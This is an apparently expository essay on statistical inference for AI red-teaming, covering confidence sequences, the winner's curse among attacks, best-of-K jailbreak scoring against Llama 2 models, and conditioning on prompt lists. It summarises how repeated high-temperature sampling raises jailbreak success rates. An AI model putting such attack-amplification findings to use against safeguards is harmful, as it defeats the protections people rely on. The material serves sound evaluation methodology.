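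*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the Bayesian argument to justify software that ends an AI evaluation once a 97% credible interval is narrower than five percentage points. In nine trial settings, the software would have cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

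Pilditch treats the Bayesian argument as only a partial defence. A string of failed attacks narrows the interval quickly, perhaps before a rare success appears. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. The paper also warns that coverage can be too low in small samples, or when the true rate is near 100% or near 0%, as it tends to be for well-defended systems.

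### Intervals that allow any stopping rule

A frequentist can keep the coverage guarantee and still let testers stop when they like. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval $I_t$ after every attempt $t$, with

$$P\{p\in I_t\ \text{for every } t\ge1\}\ge0.95.$$

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true success rate at every sample size $t$ simultaneously. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, "for every $t$" is inside the probability, so the guarantee holds whenever the attackers stop.

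One construction uses what Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, call the method of mixtures. For each candidate rate $p$, an analyst divides the average likelihood over all rates from 0% to 100% by the likelihood of $p$:

$$M_t(p)=\frac{\int_0^1 q^s(1-q)^{t-s}\,dq}{p^s(1-p)^{t-s}}.$$

If $p$ is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty, however long the game lasts. The interval therefore keeps every candidate whose ratio is below 20.

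| Result | Exact interval for a fixed run | Interval for any stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 20 | 0.13% to 24.9% | 0.01% to 34.2% |
| 20 successes in 100 | 12.7% to 29.2% | 9.3% to 34.8% |
| 0 successes in 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 7.3% |

Allowing for early stopping makes the interval substantially wider but still usable. For 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is about one and a half times as wide, and after a run with no successes, the upper limit doubles. Howard and colleagues report that one of their methods gives intervals at most twice as wide as ordinary large-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

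The ratio above assumes a single, constant success rate, which no longer exists if testers improve the attack as they go. Howard and colleagues also give methods that need neither independent observations nor a common average. For scored successes and failures, one simple version is

$$\hat p\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/0.05)}{t}}.$$

After 100 attempts the margin is 20 points, compared with at most 9.8 for the Wald formula. The ratio between the two margins grows slowly, because the double logarithm rises only from 1.7 at 100 attempts to 2.7 at a million. If the testers change the attack along the way, the interval covers the average success probability of the attempts they made, where each probability depends on what they knew before that attempt. This average may differ from the success rate of the final, improved attack.

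Saving attempts partly offsets this drawback. *CITE* (2026) tests a method that decides when repeated samples from a language model are enough to certify an answer. In an easy simulated case with at most 64 samples, the method succeeded 89% of the time and needed only about 36 samples on average. Two methods designed for a fixed number of samples succeeded 93% and 95% of the time.

### The best of twenty attacks

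Reporting the best attack causes a different problem, even when every run has a fixed size. Suppose a red team tests 20 attacks, each with a true success rate of 10%, and gives each one 100 attempts. It then reports the attack with the most successes. That attack averages about 16 successes, although it is no better than the others. Sixteen successes give a 95% Wilson interval of 10.1% to 24.4%, which just excludes the true rate of 10%.

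For any one attack, the Wilson interval contains 10% if the count is between 5 and 15. The interval for the winner is therefore right only if none of the 20 attacks has more than 15 successes:

$$P(\text{interval for the winner contains 10\%})=P(X\le15)^{20}\approx0.960^{20}\approx0.44.$$

So a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate 44% of the time, and when it misses, it nearly always overstates the danger. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It is worst when the candidates are equally good. In simulations from *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), ordinary 90% intervals for a winner covered the true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate was better than the others, and about 89% of the time when one was clearly ahead.

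A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidate attacks. With 20 attacks, each gets a 99.75% interval. All 20 intervals then contain their true success rates at least 95% of the time, if each has its stated coverage. For 16 successes, the corrected Wilson interval is 7.9% to 29.8%, and in this example the winning attack's interval contains 10% about 96% of the time.

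That guarantee is still an average over every candidate that could have won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one truly better candidate. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. A team that had picked the wrong attack would therefore also be more likely to get a misleading interval for it. This resembles Welch's problem, except that the results don't show whether the wrong attack won.

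*Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) notes that different approaches to statistics lead to opposing views on whether selection should change the analysis. A Bayesian can argue that choosing an attack doesn't alter the data or the posterior. With a separate uniform prior for each attack, 16 successes in 100 give a posterior mean success rate of 16.7%, with no allowance for the 19 attacks that did worse. A hierarchical prior would allow for them by pulling the winner's estimated rate towards the others.

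### Conditioning on the win

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask for 95% coverage among repetitions in which the same attack wins. They give the example of a drug chosen because it did best in a trial. Someone who wants to know how well that drug works needs this conditional guarantee. Coverage averaged over all repetitions may be enough for someone who only wants to know about the winning treatment, whichever it is.

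The basic method accounts for the winning margin. Suppose the best attack has 16 successes and the runner-up has 15. Given the other results, the best attack needed at least 16 to win outright, so the analyst compares its count only with counts of at least 16, instead of all counts from 0 to 100. Because 16 is the lowest of these, even a very low true rate is compatible with it, and the exact conditional interval runs from 0% to about 23%. If the winner had 30 successes and the runner-up 15, the conditional interval would be almost the same as the ordinary one.

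When many attacks are similar, the best ones often have nearly equal results, so these intervals are often too wide to be useful. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the intervals have infinite expected width when results are normally distributed.

Bakshi and colleagues avoid the sharp cutoff by selecting the attack partly at random. The attack with the highest score is usually chosen, but others can be too, with probabilities that fall exponentially as their scores fall. With 20 attacks and the paper's default setting, an attack that scores one standard deviation below another is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen.

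Since the analyst knows these probabilities, the correction is straightforward. Let $\phi(t;\mu,\sigma^2)$ be the normal density of an attack's result $t$ before selection, and let $\Lambda(t)$ be the probability of choosing that attack if its result were $t$ and the other results stayed the same. For independent attacks, the density after selection is proportional to

$$\phi(t;\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Lambda(t).$$

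The interval includes each true value $\mu$ for which the observed result falls in the middle 95% of this distribution. A narrowly winning result is no longer at the edge of the range of possible results, because the attack might have been chosen even with a slightly worse one.

In simulations with success counts, the older conditional intervals were 70% longer than the new ones when the candidates were close together and 18.5% longer when they were well separated. The new method also selected candidates nearly as well as taking the top scorers did. Using half the data for selection and the other half for estimation gave intervals of similar length but worse choices.

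Red teams would face two difficulties with this method. The theory for counts is a large-sample approximation, which is least reliable when an attack succeeds only once or twice. The team also has to use the random selection from the start. If it just took the highest rate, a reader can't apply the correction to its report, especially if the report doesn't list the other attacks.

### Testing the winner again

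A simpler remedy is to pick the attack with the most successes and then test it on 100 fresh attempts. The new count did not influence the choice, so it averages 10 successes again instead of 16, and the Wilson interval's coverage returns to 93.6%, its usual value for this success rate and number of attempts. The red team has already made 2,000 attempts, so the retest adds only 5%.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that separating selection from estimation also works when the selection was informal. Testers can follow hunches, change their minds and keep no record of why they preferred an attack. The drawback is that the final estimate leaves out the earlier results.

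The retest should use new prompts if the report is about a wider population of prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in benchmarks where developers search for the best instructions for a model. Instructions tuned on a set of questions may suit those particular questions, and retesting on them wouldn't reveal this.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the winning configuration from the search that produced it. For a search with budget $B$, they define a target of the form

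$$\theta(B)=E[\text{score on a new item of the configuration that the search returns}].$$

The red-team equivalent is the average success rate of the attacks that teams with a given budget would find. Retesting the best attack from one search estimates only that attack's success rate. Estimating the average would require repeating the search, because another team with the same budget might find a much better attack or none at all.

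### One try or 392

Different ways of counting success can also produce different target rates. The success criterion, the distribution $\mathcal D$ of harmful requests and the attacker's conditions make up what Chouldechova and colleagues call a *probabilistic threat model*. An evaluator must also say how several attempts at one request combine into a single result. For one try and for the best of $K$ tries at a request $P$, the targets are

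$$\alpha_1=P_{P\sim\mathcal D}(\text{one response succeeds}),\qquad \alpha_K=P_{P\sim\mathcal D}(\text{at least one of } K \text{ responses succeeds}).$$

Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older one, GCG, had 31%. For each prompt, Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG improved a suffix over 500 steps for each prompt, but then sampled only one response.

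If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx98\%.$$

A large gap between the two jailbreaks could therefore arise even if a single response were equally likely to succeed with either.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition. They sampled 49 responses to each of the 100 harmful prompts in the MaliciousInstruct dataset under each of the 49 settings, and under two more settings with higher temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's responses are. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the temperature increased.

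The explanation is how success is spread over the prompts. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the one-try and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when an attacker has 49 tries. An evaluator therefore can't convert an average one-try rate into a best-of-49 rate without knowing the rates for individual prompts.

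Repeating plain prompts can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. In the jailbreak study with 16 categories of prompts, the best of 17 jailbreaks had an 88% success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 tries per prompt, while plain prompts had a 31% success rate with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain prompts 50 times each at a high temperature and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point difference isn't reliable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain prompts disappeared.

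No confidence interval can fix such a comparison. If the rates of 89% and 31% each came from 100 prompts, their Wilson intervals would be about 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%. Both intervals could be valid for their own targets, and more prompts would only estimate two different quantities more precisely. The same is true of the best of 20 attacks. A team could define its target as the average highest observed rate, about 16% in the example, but that average would rise to about 18% with 100 equally weak attacks.

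An interval for the difference between two attacks' success rates is meaningful only if both rates measure the same quantity. To match them, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG by the best of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps. A reader would need a log of the individual attempts to do this. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

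## How much of the run should be held fixed?

A complete log of a run records the prompt used in every attempt. If the evaluator drew 100 prompts at random from a population of 10,000, every possible list of 100 was equally likely, however vulnerable the system is. The list is therefore ancillary, like the number of attempts or the mix of categories. Conditioning on the mix, as post-stratification does, improves the interval, but conditioning on the whole list makes the interval nearly useless for learning about the other 9,900 prompts.

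### The list of prompts as an ancillary

The usual advice on conditioning implies holding the list fixed. Lehmann and Scholz (1992), in *Ancillarity*, say that conditioning best serves its purpose when the ancillary is *maximal*, meaning that no more detailed ancillary exists. The list is more detailed than the number of attempts or the mix of categories, since it determines both.

But they also warn that conditioning "runs into difficulty" when the design includes deliberate randomisation, such as selecting a sample at random. The selection is ancillary, so an analyst who always conditioned on ancillaries would have to treat the selected sample as given, which would defeat much of the purpose of random selection.

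In a red-team run, treating the list as given means that every imagined repetition uses the same 100 prompts and only the system's answers vary. Suppose the testers had tried these prompts so often that they knew the average success rate on them was exactly 50%. The average over all 10,000 prompts could still be as low as 0.5%, if the other prompts never worked, or as high as 99.5%, if they always did. An interval would usually have to be about that wide to guarantee 95% coverage given this list, whatever the other prompts' rates are.

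The random draw makes such extremes implausible. If the other 9,900 prompts never worked, a random list would almost never have an average rate of 50%. This argument relies on lists that the evaluator might have drawn but didn't, and conditioning on the list rules those out. An evaluator who conditions on the list therefore has to ask about the success rate on these 100 prompts instead of the success rate in the population.

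Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, describe a similar limit in experiments that assign treatments at random. Random assignment supports conclusions about the patients or plots of land in the experiment, but extending them to a larger population requires that the patients or plots were also suitably selected from it. Many red teams write their own prompts instead of drawing them from a population, so an interval for a wider population assumes a draw that never took place. Miller acknowledges this, describing the population behind a benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

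### Two margins for the same run

Miller's analysis shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose prompt $i$ has its own success probability $x_i$, so that a single answer has variance $\sigma_i^2=x_i(1-x_i)$. With $n$ randomly drawn prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

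The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the answers. If we only want the success rate on these particular prompts, we can omit the first term.

In Miller's example, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $E[\sigma_i^2]=1/6$. For 100 prompts with 10 answers each, the 95% margins are

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1/12+1/60}{100}}\approx6.2\text{ points},\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1/60}{100}}\approx2.5\text{ points}.$$

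If 500 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the 95% interval is 43.8% to 56.2% for the wider population of prompts and 47.5% to 52.5% for the prompts in this run. The Wald formula treats the 1,000 attempts as independent and gives a margin of 3.1 points, which is too narrow for the population rate and too wide for the rate on these prompts. By the normal approximation, the Wald interval would contain the population rate in only 67% of runs and the rate on the chosen prompts in 98%.

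| Answers per prompt | Margin for the wider population | Margin for these 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 5.7 points | 0.8 points |

More answers to the same prompts can make the margin for those prompts as small as the evaluator likes, but the margin for the wider population can't fall below about 5.7 points without more prompts. If the testers spread the same 1,000 attempts over 1,000 prompts, the margin for the wider population would be 3.1 points instead of 6.2.

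New prompts may cost more than new answers, however. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, work out the best compromise for surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. The same formula applies here, with prompts in place of respondents. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as another answer, the best number of answers per prompt is

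$$K^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}}.$$

In Miller's example, the best number of answers per prompt is $\sqrt{2c}$, where $c$ is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of an answer. Ten answers per prompt are therefore worth collecting only if a new prompt costs about 50 times as much as an answer.

Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent. In a simple true-or-false example, a model at temperature zero always gives whichever answer was more likely before, so prompts that worked more than half the time now always work and the rest never do. One answer per prompt then gives the exact success rate on these 100 prompts, but the margin for the wider population is 9.8 points no matter how many times the testers repeat them.

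Conditional coverage can still be poor for an unlucky list. If the 100 prompts were 8 points easier than average, the wider interval, with its margin of 6.2 points, would contain the population rate in only about 8% of repetitions with those prompts. Lists at least that far from average, in either direction, occur about once in 180 runs. Unlike in Welch's example, where anyone could see from the distance that an interval was unreliable, nobody can recognise an unusually easy list without other evidence of how easy its prompts are.

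### The two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

NIST's distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all similar questions reflects the same choice. NIST's full guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (which includes logic and word problems), and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages).

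In NIST's summary, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different intervals. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary, because it treats the questions as a random sample even though they are fixed for this measure. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but a method that used repeated answers gave narrower ones, and a *generalized linear mixed model* gave the narrowest.

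A simple mixed model gives each system $j$ an ability $a_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j-d_i,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct answer. The model draws question difficulties from a shared distribution, so it also describes questions outside the benchmark. The extra precision depends on that distribution being about right.

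Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, an evaluator could say that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

NIST also used mixed models to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one that asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, the language models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. Fixing the questions would therefore narrow the interval by a larger proportion for the table task.

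*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends ordinary mixed-model estimates only when the data are dense, and Bayesian or nonparametric methods when results are sparse. It also found that the results on several agent benchmarks were consistent with no real difference between the models. A red-team run with only a few successes is likely to be similarly inconclusive.

### Where to stop conditioning

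When estimating the wider success rate, it makes sense to hold fixed the features whose shares in the population are known, and to treat the remaining differences between prompts as luck. In the population of easy and hard prompts, with rates of 50% and 2%, 100 prompts with ten answers each give a margin of 5.2 points if the mix counts as luck. If the run has 50 prompts of each kind and the evaluator holds that mix fixed, the margin is 2.3 points. This smaller margin still applies to the wider success rate, because both categories have their correct weights.

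This example is unusually favourable because all the prompts in a category have the same success rate. Real categories may explain much less of the variation. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Post-stratifying by those labels would probably not have removed much variation.

When two systems face the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each prompt, which also removes some of the luck in which prompts were drawn. Suppose the evaluator knows both systems' success rates on each prompt exactly, and each system's rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems. With 100 prompts, analysing the differences reduces the margin of error for the gap between the systems in the wider population of prompts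 from 8.0 percentage points to 5.7.

Evaluators have to make the same choice about judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examines scores that three language models gave to language learners' answers, using four scoring prompts. Its main reliability coefficient was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of possible raters, and 0.98 when they were treated as the only raters of interest. The higher figure applies only to how this panel would score the answers. A red team with a three-model jury could likewise report the success rate according to that jury or according to any competent judge, but the second claim would have to allow for disagreement between judges.

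### When two ancillaries disagree

Conditioning has another difficulty, which random sampling doesn't cause. Debabrata Basu, who proved the theorem about complete sufficient statistics, also showed that an experiment can have several maximal ancillaries. His examples from 1964 and later simplifications of them leave an analyst with two possible conditional answers and no obvious reason to prefer one. Evans and Frangakis (2022), in *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence*, give a small case with two possible truths and four outcomes:

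| Truth | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/12 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

Someone who guesses the truth that makes the outcome more probable will guess A after outcomes 1 and 4, and B after outcomes 2 and 3. Suppose outcome 1 occurs. Getting outcome 1 or 2 has probability one third under both truths, and getting outcome 1 or 3 has probability one half under both, so whether each event happens is ancillary. If A is true, the guess is right in half of the repetitions that give outcome 1 or 2, but in only a third of those that give outcome 1 or 3. Conditioning on both events would leave only outcome 1, whose probability depends on the truth.

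Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose an ancillary. In 1971 David Cox suggested choosing the one for which the amount of information varies most between its possible values, because conditioning on it matters most. The same year, George Barnard and D. A. Sprott preferred an ancillary that respects the symmetry of the problem. Lehmann and Scholz give a case with two normally distributed measurements in which Cox's rule doesn't distinguish between two ancillaries but Barnard and Sprott's does. Reid and Cox call such criteria "somewhat ad hoc", but say that only a few models need them.

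Evans and Frangakis propose conditioning only on an ancillary that remains ancillary when the probabilities of any other ancillary change. Neither ancillary in their example meets this condition. Suppose the experiment were redesigned so that outcome 1 or 2 came up half the time instead of a third, with nothing else changed. Outcome 1 or 3 would then have a probability of 1/2 under A but 7/16 under B, so it would no longer be ancillary. The rule therefore leaves nothing to condition on, and the analyst would report the unconditional accuracy, which is one half if A is true. Evans and Frangakis acknowledge that this often happens, but they think the rule is right to reject the other ancillaries.

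This objection is weaker for the features of a run that evaluators would normally condition on. The number of attempts, the mix of categories and the number of tries per prompt can all be read from the list of prompts. If the list is ancillary, an evaluator can hold any combination of these features fixed without contradiction, and only has to decide how much detail to include.

### Lost power and Brown's paradox

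Conditioning can also reduce a test's power, as Welch argued. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, explains the trade-off with a version of Cox's two-instrument example. A coin toss decides whether the measurements have a variance of 1 or 4, and the experimenter tests whether their mean is 0 or 1.

With nine measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each variance, the test has a 67.7% chance of detecting a mean of 1. The most powerful test with a 5% false-alarm rate overall has a 68.9% chance. It gains only 1.2 percentage points, and does so by allowing false alarms in 3.1% of experiments with the precise measurements and 6.9% of those with the imprecise ones, so anyone with imprecise measurements faces more false alarms than the stated 5%. Lehmann and Scholz add that the loss of efficiency from conditioning typically disappears as samples grow.

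A stranger objection comes from regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several predictors. Brown (1990), in *An Ancillarity Paradox Which Appears in Multiple Linear Regression*, studied the usual estimate of the intercept, the average outcome when every predictor is zero. With fixed predictors, the estimate is *admissible*, meaning no other estimate has an expected squared error that is never larger and sometimes smaller. If there are at least three predictors and they vary randomly around zero, it is no longer admissible. In that case the predictors are ancillary, so many statisticians would have expected their distribution to make no difference.

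The explanation lies in how regression corrects for an unbalanced sample. If $\bar Y$ is the average outcome, $\bar V$ the list of average predictor values and $\hat\beta$ the estimated effects of the predictors, the usual estimate is

$$\hat\alpha=\bar Y-\bar V^{\mathsf T}\hat\beta.$$

Errors in the estimated effects therefore contribute to the error in the intercept. With three or more predictors, shrinking all the estimated effects slightly can reduce this error on average over random samples. But for a particular $\bar V$, shrinkage increases the error for some values of the true effects.

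A red team that adjusted its success rate for prompt length, language and topic would make a similar correction, although pass-or-fail outcomes don't meet Brown's assumption of normally distributed errors. The paradox shows that ignoring an ancillary's distribution can reduce average accuracy, but not that a conditional interval has the wrong coverage for the sample in hand. The better estimates are more accurate on average over random sets of predictors, so someone who has already observed one set could still question whether performance over other sets should matter to them.

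### The case for average coverage

Lehmann prefers the more powerful unconditional test for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects samples to decide whether to accept batches of goods and cares about the long-run frequency of errors. For a scientific question about one case, he prefers the conditional test, and he quotes R. A. Fisher's view that if a researcher knows a coin toss affected the result, "it is certain that he ought not to forget it".

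A laboratory or regulator that assesses 1,000 systems a year is in some ways like the buyer. If its intervals have 95% average coverage, it can expect about 50 of them to miss the true value, and can plan its retests and safety margins accordingly. Average coverage also takes fewer simulations to check. By Hou and Wang's formula, 2,000 simulated repetitions estimate a coverage of 95% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Checking 20 kinds of run separately with the same precision would take 40,000 repetitions.

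But the average can hide a serious failure. Hou and Wang give an example in which intervals have 99% coverage on nine tenths of tasks and 59% on the rest:

$$0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.59=0.95.$$

For the regulator, that would mean about 9 misses among 900 systems and 41 among the other 100. A regulator usually approves or rejects systems one at a time. If the smaller group is, for example, the systems tested in a particular language, the regulator knows before deciding on any of them that the interval is much less reliable than 95%. The greater reliability of the other 900 intervals doesn't help the users or developers of those 100 systems.

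Average coverage is a better guide when nobody can tell the unreliable runs from the others, or when a mistake about one system offsets a mistake about another. Lehmann resolves the conflict by first deciding which repetitions the probabilities should refer to, then looking for the most powerful procedure. In Lehmann's view, that decision depends on the purpose of the analysis, so no general theory can settle it.

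Lehmann also asks for "truth in advertising" when a procedure doesn't achieve its nominal level. The analyst should state the actual level, conditional or unconditional, or at least its range. In Hou and Wang's example, a regulator that published the 95% average would also have to publish the 99% and 59% figures.
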